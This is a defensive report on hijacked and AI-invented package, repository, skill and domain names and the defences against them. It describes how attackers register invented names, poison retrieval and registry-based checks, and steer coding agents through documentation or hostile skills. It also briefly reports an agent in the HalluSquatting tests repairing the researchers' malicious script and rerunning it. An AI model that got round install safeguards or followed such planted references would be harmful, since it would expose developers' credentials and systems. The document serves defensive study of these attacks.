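Skill marketplaces often link an entry to a GitHub repository that stores the skill's files. If the repository's owner abandons the account name, a stranger may be able to take it over and change what the entry leads to, while the skill keeps its title, description and reputation.

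For *Malicious Or Not* (2026), Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found some in abandoned repositories that an attacker could hijack. Their work also suggests that such skills are a small part of a large ecosystem. Automated scanners had marked up to 46.8% of the skills in some marketplaces as malicious, but only 0.52% still looked suspicious when the researchers also considered the surrounding repositories.

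That 0.52% is not an estimate of how many skills have lapsed names, because a skill in an abandoned repository can be harmless and pass every check of its contents until somebody takes over the account.

Listings of MCP servers have a similar weakness. In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) examined 67,057 servers from six public registries and found that attackers could hijack a substantial number of them. They attributed this to registries accepting entries without proper checks.

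AI systems are the intended users of skills and MCP servers, so any successful takeover would affect them directly. These studies found openings for attackers, but no confirmed case has come to light of an agent receiving a skill that was hijacked because its owner had abandoned a name. Nobody appears to have counted the web links inside skills that lead to expired domains.

Lapsed links would be hard to correct once copied, as `react-codeshift` was, because correcting the original skill doesn't change the copies. Aikido tells developers to search their own code for the `react-codeshift` command and replace it, and they would have to do the same for a copied link.

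### Taking over a maintainer's email

An attacker can sometimes take over an existing package by buying the expired domain in its maintainer's email address and resetting the account's password. This happened in May 2022 to `ctx`, a small Python package that shortened the syntax for dictionary lookups. The maintainer had published the last version in 2014, and the email domain had since expired. According to PyPI's incident report, somebody registered the domain on 14 May and completed a password reset about twelve minutes later.

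The new holder of the account deleted the old releases and uploaded altered ones. The new versions collected the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords and access keys, and sent them to an outside server. PyPI removed the package on 24 May, after about 27,000 downloads of the altered versions, though mirrors probably made some of these.

The same person had also taken over phpass and later described both takeovers as security research. As with PhantomRaven, the code collected far more data than a researcher needed to show that the method worked.

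The best count of accounts exposed in this way comes from *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan et al., 2022), which examined 1.63 million packages and found 2,818 maintainers whose email domains had expired. They controlled 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of the total, though two-factor authentication may have protected some of their accounts. The figure is out of date as a measure of current risk because npm has since tightened its login rules. PyPI has also tightened its rules and now watches for expiring email domains.

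There is no sign that AI was involved in the `ctx` takeover, which happened six months before the release of ChatGPT. A coding agent that installed the package during those ten days would have received the altered version too. Looking up the name first would not have helped much, because the agent would have found the correct package in the correct account, with years of history.

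## What registries, platforms and brand owners can do

A stranger took over the PyPI package `ctx` by having a password-reset link sent to an address on a lapsed domain. Registries can refuse to send reset links to such addresses. Registries and platforms can also make many names impossible to claim, which protects everyone who follows a bad reference to one of them, including people and agents that don't check it. But a rule that stops squatters may also stop honest developers, who want short, sensible names too.

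### Dead email domains

Since 2025, PyPI has checked the domains in its users' email addresses through Domainr, a service from the cloud company Fastly that reports a domain's status. When a domain enters the redemption period, in which only its former holder can recover it, PyPI marks the addresses on it as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. By mid-August 2025, PyPI had marked 1,800 addresses as unverified, about 1,500 of them in the first round of checks and the rest at roughly 30 a week.

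PyPI chose to run these checks every 30 days. That should be often enough for endings such as .com, where the redemption period is also 30 days.

The check looks for expiring domains, so it misses domains bought directly from their owners. It presumably also misses domains that changed hands before the first round in April 2025, since those would have looked like any other active domain. Some country-code domains skip the redemption period, and registrars may auction an expired domain before that period begins.

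Account recovery is another weak point. PyPI may ask a locked-out user for proof from their accounts on other services, but if those accounts use the same expired domain for email, whoever buys the domain may be able to supply that proof too. PyPI therefore advises people with a custom domain to add a second address from a large provider such as Gmail, and to turn on two-factor authentication for their other accounts.

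All this costs maintainers very little. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, supported PyPI's side of it.

### Retired names

When an account is renamed, GitHub permanently retires the names of the account's repositories that had more than 100 clones or more than 100 uses of GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, in the previous week. It also retires the names of repositories that contain an action listed on its marketplace, and of public container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) with more than 5,000 downloads.

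The same rules apply to repositories when somebody deletes an account. GitHub says the username itself becomes available to anyone after 90 days.

Retiring a repository name has little downside, because it affects only a new holder of the username who wants that name. But one week of clones is a poor test of whether people still depend on a project. A library that gets 90 clones a week for years has no protection, and neither does one that a few important systems fetch once a month. Retirement also doesn't stop the new holder from publishing other repositories under a username that people recognise.

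GitHub could close this gap by never releasing a username. It would slowly run out of good names, but it already accepts some of that loss by refusing requests to free usernames that merely look inactive.

Hugging Face's current rule on reusing names is harder to establish. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, the Unit 42 study of abandoned model names, that the name of a deleted account became available again. In a July 2026 forum thread, *How to change your username*, a volunteer searched the documentation and past staff replies for the rule on renamed organisations. They found a promise of redirects when a single model moves, but nothing on whether an organisation's old name stays reserved or for how long.

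An organisation that moves its models can avoid the problem by keeping the old account open, which costs nothing. Its users can't force it to keep the account and may not notice if it closes.

Companies that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues have to protect their customers separately. Google's daily scan labels a model whose owner has disappeared as "verification unsuccessful", and customers can no longer deploy it through Vertex AI. But Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names on Kaggle, another Google site, so a fix in one catalogue doesn't necessarily protect users of another.

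### Names that nobody can register

A registry can refuse to let anyone register an invented name. Retiring the name isn't an option, because nobody has ever owned it. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. It also normalises names, ignoring capitalisation and treating hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. A stranger therefore can't register a name that differs from an existing one only in those ways, and if a model gets only the punctuation of a name wrong, the name still leads to the right package.

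In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI and the security company Socket a list of package names that all five tested models had invented. PyPI replied that 41 of the names could be registered under its rules, but did not say which. By Churilov's count, the list then included 109 PyPI names, so the existing rules would have blocked about 60% of them. This figure is approximate because Churilov later corrected the list.

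Socket judged six of the 18 npm names not exploitable. Four were in the web framework Ember's scope, one was an existing package, and one was a security placeholder for malware that npm had removed. The other 12 npm names and the 41 PyPI names make up the widely repeated figure of 53.

Scopes look more useful if we count how often the models produced each name. In Churilov's corrected list, the four Ember names account for 148 of the 209 npm mentions (71%). Nobody had to predict these names, because the owner of a scope controls every name in it, including names that models have not invented yet.

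A registry adds a placeholder only after somebody has published malware under the name. It stops the next attacker from using the name, which matters because models keep suggesting names after the malware is gone. npm doesn't seem to leave a placeholder every time. The models Churilov tested also suggested 15 npm names whose packages had been unpublished, and two of those were on record as malware.

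A registry also has to enforce its scopes. ClawHub's plugins have npm-style scopes too, and its guidelines required publishers to own the scope they used. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that in June 2026 the company Manifold Security found 23 plugins from unrelated accounts under ClawHub's own official scopes. ClawHub had not reserved those scopes for every plugin already published. According to HEAL Security, ClawHub unlisted all 23 within two days and added a process for disputing names.

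A well-enforced scope protects people only if the model gets the scope right. In the HalluSquatting study, the models invented the account name in GitHub addresses, which works much like a scope. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms could require every repository name to be unique, or forbid new repositories from reusing an existing name under a different owner.

This would stop the attack they tested, but it seems far too disruptive. Developers routinely copy a project to their own account under the same name to work on it, and thousands of unrelated projects have names like "website" or "notes". The first person to use a name could also block a later, better-known project from using it.

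### Registering names before an attacker does

A brand owner or maintainer can claim a likely name without waiting for the registry to block it. For web domains, the main cost is the annual fee. Unit 42 reported about 250,000 unregistered domains for 913 brands, or around 270 per brand. At $10 a year each, registering them all would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2,700 per brand. The 250,000 figure is probably an upper estimate, so the actual cost might be much lower.

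A large bank could easily afford that. A credit union might find it harder to justify, and Netcraft's test suggests that models get the addresses of small institutions wrong more often. The list would also keep growing, because Unit 42 tested only two models and later models will invent other names. A sensible owner would register only the few names that several models produce.

The owner then has to keep paying to renew the domain. If a company registers an invented domain, points it at its real website and lets it lapse five years later, the domain may by then have links, regular visitors and residual trust that it lacked before the company registered it.

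Invented package names cost nothing to register, but there are thousands of them, and someone has to keep attackers out of the accounts that hold them. Defensive registration can also break the registries' rules, and a volunteer who claimed 500 invented names to protect others would look just like a squatter. PyPI removes empty packages that only hold a name, npm forbids squatting, and GitHub says account names are for "immediate and active use" and prohibits holding them in reserve.

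The registries have good reason to be suspicious of empty packages, because a publisher can add harmful code in an update at any time. Two of the invented names in Churilov's data now lead to empty packages. Either publisher could be a defender, a developer planning a project or an attacker waiting to release a harmful update, and the registry's public records don't show which.

Domains are somewhat easier to judge than packages, which usually come with little more than an account name. Unit 42 compares a new domain's registrar, name servers and registered organisation with those of the brand's known websites, and it stops watching a domain that turns out to be harmless.

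Blocking a package name is generally better than registering it. A blocked name needs no account that an attacker could steal, and installing it fails with an error that a person or agent can notice. If somebody registers the name as an empty package, installation succeeds, and a tool that only checks whether the package exists will approve it.

An alias may be better still when the intended target is obvious. Spira and colleagues propose that platforms register the names AI systems are likely to invent and redirect them to the original project, so that users get what they asked for. But the platform has to decide which project a wrong name was meant to reach, and a wrong name that works will probably spread into more documentation.

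### Watching for new registrations

Most invented names will never attract an attacker, so it may make more sense to watch them than to buy them. Unit 42 keeps a watchlist of unregistered domains that models produce and checks new registrations against it. When one matches, its system examines the domain's owner and content. The system detected the fake postal marketplace on the day the attacker registered the domain, and the site offering a fake postal app within hours.

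Acting quickly matters because blocklists mostly depend on a domain's history, and a new domain has none. In the cases Unit 42 observed, attackers put harmful content online within hours of registering a domain. If the name is already on a watchlist, a filter can treat the domain as suspicious from the start.

A simpler alternative, which requires no predictions, is for a company to block every domain registered in the past month. A watchlist should cause fewer false alarms, but Unit 42 has not published the false-alarm rate for its list, so outsiders can't tell how much better it is. Customers also pay for Unit 42's protection, and a brand that isn't a customer may never learn that its name is on the list.

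Package registries could do something similar at little cost. People registered the invented names in Churilov's data at a rate of roughly one a week, so a registry with the list could have had a person inspect every one of those packages. Collecting the models' answers cost about $1,160 in fees, a small sum for a service that millions of developers use, though the registry would need to repeat the exercise as new models came out.

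The earliest registration came 13 days after the start of the period Churilov measured, but the typical one came much later, so a registry would usually have time to act on a new list.

When somebody tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry's server records a failed lookup. A registry could use these records to decide which names to block first. They may be a better source than any test of models, because they list the missing packages that people and programs actually requested rather than the names that models wrote in answer to researchers' questions.

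The same logs would also help an attacker, since each entry is a name that somebody has already tried to install. They include the names of companies' private packages, because badly configured installers request them from the public registry. Publishing the logs, which some people in the field call "toxic waste", would therefore make both dependency confusion and slopsquatting easier.

A registry can use its logs of failed lookups without publishing them. It can count the requests for each missing name, discard anything that identifies a user, and block or review the most requested names. The counts would need interpretation, because typing mistakes, deleted packages and automated scanners also produce failed lookups. No registry appears to have published how many of its failed lookups come from names that models invented.

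### The dispute over who is responsible

The HalluSquatting study prompted an unusually open argument about who should deal with invented names. Spira and colleagues reported their findings to model developers, application makers and platforms in the first half of 2026 and published the replies.

| Organisation | Reply | Reason or plan |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Not a security risk | Creating repositories under available names is expected, and nobody bypassed a control |
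| Cline | Will consider changes | May add warnings or limits |
| Cursor | Not eligible for a bounty | Excludes prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository |
| Google | Passed to a product team | The team will decide whether a fix is needed |
| OpenAI | Out of scope for its bounty programmes | Excludes model output without a separate, verifiable effect on a covered service |
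| Anthropic | Out of scope for its bounty programme | Excludes hallucinations, other companies' products and dependency hijacking |
| xAI | Out of scope for its bounty programme | Sent the researchers to its safety team, which acknowledged the report |
| OpenClaw | Out of scope | Treats a skill as trusted once the user installs it |
| NanoClaw | Not a vulnerability | The attack stayed inside the agent's container |
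| ClawHub | Accepts that there is a risk | Considering reserved aliases and closer checks on similar names |

GitHub is right that nobody broke into anything, and it could hardly let new users join if it treated every free account name as a vulnerability. But it already retires names to protect people who follow old links, so it accepts some responsibility for where a name leads. Those names have a known history, whereas to guard against invented names, GitHub would have to predict which free names models will produce. It could probably predict them well, because failed attempts to clone missing repositories reach its servers.

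OpenAI and Anthropic addressed only whether their bounty programmes cover the problem. A bounty works best for a specific flaw that a company can reproduce and fix. Anyone can make a model invent a name, so a company that paid for each example would face endless claims. Anthropic also correctly pointed out that none of the applications in the study was its own.

These are reasonable grounds for refusing a payment, but whether the companies should try to reduce the errors is a separate question. Anthropic gave the researchers another address for reports about model behaviour, but they had received no answer from it when they wrote the paper. They also told security engineers at OpenAI about the problem.

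The replies from Cursor and OpenClaw are less convincing. Both treated the attack as a user's decision to trust a stranger's files. In the tests, the user had asked for a real project or skill, and the agent chose the stranger's copy. OpenClaw does have to limit what it takes responsibility for, since any skill can misuse the permissions a user gives it, but the limit it chose makes sense only if the user got the skill they asked for.

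ClawHub replied that when an assistant turns a request into the wrong name, the weakness is in the assistant, and that the marketplace has a flaw only if there is a way past its security checks. It argued that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans skills and can block their download. The researchers had published only harmless copies, so they could not show otherwise. However, they pointed to another study that had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which suggests that scanning alone is not enough.

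Some of the changes ClawHub was considering in May would address both problems: reserving high-risk aliases, checking for near-copies of existing names when a skill is published, and making assistants look up a skill's details before installing it.

The dispute process that followed in June gives ClawHub's staff some of the necessary powers. According to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, they can reserve a name, transfer it, hide a listing, or add an alias or redirect. Claimants can offer evidence such as a project's official documentation, control of a matching web domain or ownership of the same scope on npm.

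This process works best for a name that somebody has already taken. To protect an unclaimed name this way, a maintainer has to file a public request, which could draw attention to the name before staff act. Claimants can, however, ask for a private channel for sensitive evidence. ClawHub does not seem to have said publicly whether it has reserved the aliases it mentioned in May.

Researchers can also have trouble finding somewhere to report these risks. Churilov tried to report the invented npm names to npm in April 2026, but its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site led to a bounty programme that didn't suit a list of unregistered names. Churilov sent the names to Socket, which could assess but not block them.

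## What models, agents and installers can check

Socket couldn't block the invented names that Churilov sent it, but a developer's own tools can avoid writing, fetching or installing them. Of the four conditions for an attack, registries and platforms control only whether a stranger can register the name. Models, agents and installers can address the other three. Changes to the model aim to prevent the wrong reference, checks can catch it before a download or installation, and isolation limits the harm.

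### Limiting a model to real package names

A model writes a package name one token at a time, so the software running the model can rule out wrong tokens along the way. Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor to do this for PyPI. It starts when a code block in the model's output contains `pip install`. From there to the end of the line, it sets a token's probability to zero unless a name on its list of 706,618 packages begins with the string that token would produce. The model can end the name only when the name matches a complete entry on the list.

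The researchers tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 1.8% and 11.6% of the models' answers contained an invented package without PackMonitor, and none did with it. Using it made answers take 7% to 28% longer on average.

The zero follows from the design, since the researchers graded the answers against the same kind of list that PackMonitor enforced. The test does show that the method is fast enough to use with a whole registry. Preparing the list takes about four seconds, but PackMonitor does this once and can then load the result in less than a tenth of a second.

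PackMonitor also left the models' scores unchanged on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. This is weak evidence that it does no harm, because HumanEval problems involve writing functions, not install commands, so PackMonitor would hardly ever have intervened.

If the model has already started writing an invented name, PackMonitor makes it finish with a real one that begins the same way, which may belong to an unrelated package. The developer may then install software that has nothing to do with the task, whereas the invented name would have caused an installation error. The researchers checked whether the names were real, but not whether the packages were suitable.

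PackMonitor also covers only install commands in chat answers. The researchers didn't test it on dependency files, container build files or agents. It needs control over the choice of each token, so a company that offers a model as a service could add it, but people who use the model through that service usually can't.

### Changing the model

Another approach is to train the model to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers without invented packages. DeepSeek-Coder's mention rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%. But their scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama, and few developers would accept such a large loss of coding ability.

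Model editing changes a much smaller part of the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called BOUND in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They collected prompts that made a model invent a package in at least three of five attempts. BOUND uses 50 of these prompts to find the five weight matrices (large tables of learned numbers) that most affect the model's choice between real and invented names. It attaches small trainable additions to those matrices and leaves the original numbers unchanged. Training then makes the real names from the model's earlier answers more likely and the invented ones less likely, with a penalty for changing other output.

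The table gives average mention rates for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The rates for install commands and code are calculated from the results for each model. All the rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that often caused mistakes.

| Task | Before editing | After editing | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
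| Recommending packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

BOUND therefore helped most with the task used in training, and least with code. That is disappointing, because an invented name does more damage in code that a developer or agent runs than in a list of suggestions. Coding ability changed little, though. Two of the models lost about 1.4 percentage points on HumanEval, and the third gained 0.6.

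The study also shows that the share of invented names can be misleading on its own. In the install-command test, full fine-tuning and an older editing method both reduced Llama 3.1's mention rate to zero, but only because the model had stopped naming packages.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) presents Adaptive Unlearning, a form of unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing something it has learned. The model answers programming prompts, and software looks up each package name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Training then suppresses the invented names and is designed to preserve the model's other behaviour. The method repeatedly alters the prompts and collects new answers, so training covers a wide range of situations in which the model might invent a name. BOUND, by contrast, uses a fixed set of 50 prompts for training.

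### Oracle poisoning

PackMonitor and Adaptive Unlearning both depend on the package registry to distinguish real names from invented ones. An attacker can defeat this check by registering an invented name, because the lookup then finds a package and the method labels the name as valid.

Once an attacker registers an invented name, PackMonitor would allow it after the next update of its list. A training method that used a fresh copy of the registry would stop suppressing the name and might reward the model for writing it. Churilov concludes that the opportunity for this kind of poisoning exists but is rare, since only about 1% of the invented names in that study gained owners within about six months.

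An old list of package names excludes any name an attacker registered after the list was made, but it also excludes every legitimate package published since. Anyone who maintains such a list has to choose between blocking new packages and trusting them. PackMonitor's list had about 150,000 fewer names than PyPI had in November 2026.

BOUND uses a better labeling rule, which counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. An attacker who learns a name from the model's answers will normally register it after that date, so the name still counts as invented. The rule rejects few well-founded recommendations, because a model without a search tool can hardly know about a package released after its cutoff.

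The rule fails when an attacker registers a name that an older model invented, and a newer model with a cutoff after the registration invents the same name. The name then counts as valid for the newer model.

### Giving the model more information or a second try

Some defences change how a model produces an answer without retraining it. In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared seven of these on eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval worked best on average, lowering the mention rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. It searches a registry for five packages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.

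Despite that average, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript and raised the rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Gemma 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect a problem with how they indexed or searched the npm packages. Retrieval also gave mixed results in the PackMonitor tests, where it lowered one model's mention rate from 8.4% to 5.8% but slightly raised another's.

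Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered the average to 25.6%. That is no better than always choosing the most probable token, which takes much less computing. Three more elaborate methods of adjusting the token probabilities did no better on average than making no adjustment.

The results changed when the prompts told the models to install packages that don't exist. Retrieval or self-criticism gave the lowest mention rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate for Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, but in Ruby no defence brought any model below 55%. Methods that only adjust probabilities are unlikely to work against a misleading prompt, because the prompt makes the false name more probable and these methods don't check it against outside information.

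Attackers can also poison retrieval. A package description written to match common requests may get the package into the prompt, where the model will probably treat it as a good suggestion.

### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

Most advice to developers about slopsquatting is to check that a package exists before installing it. An agent can do this with one request to the registry. But installing a nonexistent package fails anyway, so the check mostly reveals the same error earlier. The check is more useful when a model adds a package name to a dependency file that nobody will use until later, because a stranger could register the name in the meantime.

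Checking that a package name exists doesn't catch a real name that belongs to the wrong package. `tabula`, the old text formatter that models suggest in place of the PDF tool `tabula-py`, passes the check. Schipper gives `haystack` as another example. On PyPI it is a tool for searching a program's memory, while the AI framework that a model probably means is called `haystack-ai`. These mistakes may only waste a developer's time, but a malicious package registered under an invented name would pass too.

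The check also rejects some correct names, such as `@ember/service`, which code can import even though it isn't a separate package. Private packages and tools that exist only on the developer's computer are also missing from the public registry.

Schipper used logs to list every package that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026, then checked the names against the registries. Of 34 distinct names, only one was missing, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool. An existence check would have raised one false alarm that month and caught nothing. Schipper's first script for reading the logs also mistook three ordinary words, including `both` and `installation`, for package names, and all three existed in the registries. One developer's logs can't give a reliable error rate, but they show that a name's existence means little when registries hold millions of names.

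### Checking a package's age and publisher

A package's public record often contains more useful signs of trouble. The package may be only a few days old, have a single release or lack a link to its source code. Raj and Sahu added a check of this record to their detector, which looks up a name on PyPI and passes ten features of the name and its record to a classifier. Two features, the number of maintainers and whether the record links to GitHub, provide 82% of the classifier's signal. A rule that flagged a package only if it had no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did about as well.

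An attacker could beat that rule in a minute by adding a GitHub link. The researchers didn't test an attacker who tried to make the record look normal. They also warn that PyPI's public interface usually lists zero maintainers, which could cause false alarms for small, honest packages. They expect the detector to flag new legitimate packages for months after release.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) gives each warning a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%. A package registered in the past 180 days gets 40% if it has only one release, 30% if it has no named author, and 25% if its description is missing or one word long. The researchers chose the three lower figures by judgement rather than measurement.

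In a test on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, the detector's checks on package age and metadata added ten warnings, all about two real packages. The checks caught no additional invented names. Counting these warnings as false alarms lowered the detector's precision, the share of warnings that were correct, from 95.6% to 91.5%.

The researchers still see the ten warnings as a reason to use the metadata, because an attacker's package could have a similar record. But nothing suggests that either package is malicious, and the models hadn't invented the names, because the prompts had asked for these packages by name. To find out whether such a detector works, someone would have to test it on known malicious packages and a large sample of new, legitimate ones.

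False alarms matter more when real cases are rare. Hillah and colleagues found no invented imports in the 1,134 pieces of code that came from realistic programming tasks. The only two names missing from PyPI were import names of well-known packages. These tasks mostly used popular libraries, so the result doesn't mean that models have stopped inventing names. But a team doing ordinary work might see mainly false alarms, so a low-confidence warning is better used to request a review than to block an installation.

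The tool also needs a way to fix an answer after it flags a name. Raj and Sahu's system asked the model to try again, which fixed 28 of 114 flagged answers. It then passed the remaining failures to a larger model from the same family, which fixed 14 of 85. The two models often invented the same names, so Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from a different company. That might help, although models from several companies invent some of the same names.

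### Before an agent fetches anything

The most effective check for repositories so far is to search before downloading. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, Cursor CLI usually chose the correct owner when it searched first, but almost never did without searching. An application could require this search every time, so that whether it happens doesn't depend on how the user words the request.

A search can correct an invented name before the agent follows it. It is less useful for a name that has a new owner, because old tutorials and official documentation may still recommend that name. A search can also lead to a hostile copy of a project, as Island's experiments with AI assistants showed. The agent should therefore check that the owner matches the one given on the project's own website, rather than take the first result.

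*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested what coding agents do when a project's documentation sends them to the wrong package. The agents followed the installation instructions without questioning the package's name, source or version, even though the models recognised the attack when asked about the same instructions directly.

In the study, adding a short security prompt and a hook closed most of this gap. The prompt reminded the agent to be careful, and the hook, a fixed program, checked names, sources and versions before any code from the package ran. The hook is more dependable because text that the agent reads can't make the hook skip a check. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that hostile skills can also steer an agent's choice of packages.

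### Approved lists and internal mirrors

A company can allow only packages on an approved list. It can enforce the list through an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of the approved packages and is the only place from which the company's computers may install packages. An attempt to install a package with an invented name then fails, even if a stranger has registered the name publicly and the agent hasn't checked it.

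A company package mirror is probably the strongest protection against slopsquatting, but the company has to review each new package. Judging by Bloom's figures on how much agents install, this could be a lot of work, and slow reviews would tempt developers to bypass the mirror.

Some mirrors automatically fetch any missing package from the public registry, so they give no protection against invented names. An approved package can also get a new owner, and the mirror then helps only if it keeps serving the old copy until someone has reviewed the new version.

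### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a content hash for each file. When someone installs the project again, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its recorded hash. This protects later installations from a new owner of a package name who changes the files, just as image hashes protect a dataset from changed images.

The `ctx` takeover shows the benefit of locking a dependency to a specific version. The attacker had deleted the old releases, so a project locked to one of them would have failed to install, and its developers would have noticed. A project that accepted the newest version would have received the attacker's code.

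A lockfile doesn't help with the first installation. If an agent chooses a malicious package, the lockfile records the malicious file's hash, and everyone who later installs the project gets that file. Lockfiles also don't cover commands such as `npx`, which documentation and skills often use to run a package that isn't part of the project.

Programs can check repositories in a similar way. Git, the system that GitHub and Hugging Face use to store files, identifies each saved state of a repository by a hash. If a program asks for a particular hash, the new holder of an abandoned account name can't substitute different files. As with a lockfile, this only helps if somebody chose the right repository in the first place.

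### Waiting periods

Many package managers can now refuse any version published in the past day or the past few days. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* explains that people have discovered recent attacks quickly because the attackers tried to steal as much as possible in a short time. A short wait gives researchers and registries time to remove a malicious version before it reaches most users.

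Waiting three days before installing a new release makes sense for a popular package that someone has hijacked, because thousands of people install it and one of them soon notices. A package under an invented name may get only a few downloads a day, so it could go unnoticed for much longer. Its publisher can also upload it months before a model recommends it, and by then a three-day wait offers no protection.

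The August 2026 flood of npm packages drew attention within days, so a short wait would probably have stopped many installations. A three-day wait would have helped less with the altered versions of `ctx`, which were available for about ten days, because it would have protected users for less than a third of that time.

A long wait would work better, but it delays fixes for security flaws unless the user makes exceptions, which npm has a setting for. One compromise would be to accept new versions of packages that a project already uses once they are a few days old, but to require a package that is new to the project to be several months old. An attacker could still wait that long, but would have to keep the package looking harmless the whole time.

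### Install scripts

An npm package can include scripts that run automatically during installation. If the installer blocks them, a malicious package cannot do harm just by being installed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. The change also covers packages that trigger a build without declaring a script, a loophole that, according to Socket, attackers had already used.

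Version 12 also refuses packages from arbitrary web addresses by default. PhantomRaven relied on fetching a second package from the publisher's server and running it automatically, so the new defaults would probably have blocked it.

Even when install scripts are blocked, a package's code still runs when a program imports it. Blocking them protects a developer who notices the mistake before running the program, but an agent will often install a package and run the program straight away. It does even less for `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it.

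Some legitimate packages also need their scripts. One was `bignum`, whose abandoned storage address an attacker took over. A developer who had allowed the script because the package was trustworthy would still have received the attacker's file.

### Isolation and human approval

An agent will sometimes run the wrong code, and isolation limits the harm when it does. The agent works in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files it needs, with no passwords, access keys or personal data. Restricting its internet access makes it harder for malicious code to send anything out. Isolation is the most general of these defences because it helps whether the name was invented, deleted or hijacked.

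Running an agent in a container doesn't make its work safe to use afterwards. If the agent adds a malicious package to a project there, the package can run with full permissions when a colleague opens the project or the company deploys it. Isolation also doesn't help much if the container holds credentials. An agent that publishes software from inside its container needs publishing keys, and malicious code in the container could use them too.

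Human approval adds a check before an agent follows a reference. It worked at Softjourn, where an engineer noticed that a recommended package was only days old. But a plausible package name alone gives a person little to judge by, so an approval request would be more useful if it also showed the publisher, the package's age and whether the project had used the package before. People also stop reading requests if they see too many, so it would help to ask only about packages that are new to a project.

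### What is on by default in late 2026

The main JavaScript package managers now block install scripts by default, but they differ on waiting periods. The table combines release dates and defaults from Stephane Robert's blog with the University of Cambridge's description of Yarn.

| Package manager | Dependencies' install scripts | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 (July 2026) | Off unless allowed | Available, but off |
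| pnpm 11 (April 2026) | Off unless allowed | 24 hours |
| Recent versions of Yarn | Off | 3 days |

pnpm had already turned off install scripts in January 2025, 18 months before npm. Bun, another JavaScript tool, runs scripts only from packages that the project lists as trusted. These defaults protect only people who use recent versions. Late releases of npm 11 warn about the changes but don't enforce them.

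Python gives less protection during installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* notes that `pip install` can run code from a package's setup file. It also states that no mainstream package manager treats installation as security-sensitive, but that claim was already out of date for JavaScript when the paper appeared in July 2026.

Public documentation for coding agents doesn't seem to describe any default check on a new package's age or publisher. An agent that installs packages through npm, pnpm or Yarn gets that program's protection. But if the agent can edit the project's settings, it can clear an error by allowing a script that the program had blocked. One agent in the HalluSquatting tests did something similar when it repaired the researchers' malicious script and ran it again. Claude Code's default mode has asked for approval less often since August 2026. Companies that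 want firm limits should therefore set them in a package mirror or a hook that the agent can't change.

### The defences compared

The table rates each defence against invented names and against names that have passed from an honest owner to someone else. The ratings are judgements, because hardly anyone has tested these defences against real attacks.

| Defence | Invented package | Invented repository or skill | Invented web domain | Name that changed hands |
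|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting names during generation | Strong until the list includes an attacker's package | Untested | Untested | None |
| Editing or unlearning | Partial | Untested | Untested | None |
| Existence check | None once registered | None once registered | None once registered | None |
| Age and publisher check | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial, but misses hijacked accounts |
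| Search before fetching | Partial | Strong in tests, but may find hostile copies | Partial | Weak |
| Approved list or mirror | Strong | Strong if it covers them | Strong if it covers them | Strong if it keeps old copies |
| Lockfile or other content hash | None on first use | None on first use | None on first use | Strong after a good first download |
| Waiting period | Weak against a patient attacker | Not a standard option | Partial | Partial |
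| Install scripts off | Partial | None | Does not apply | Partial for packages |
| Isolation without credentials | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm to agents, not to people who enter passwords | Limits harm |
| Human approval | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak, because the name looks familiar |
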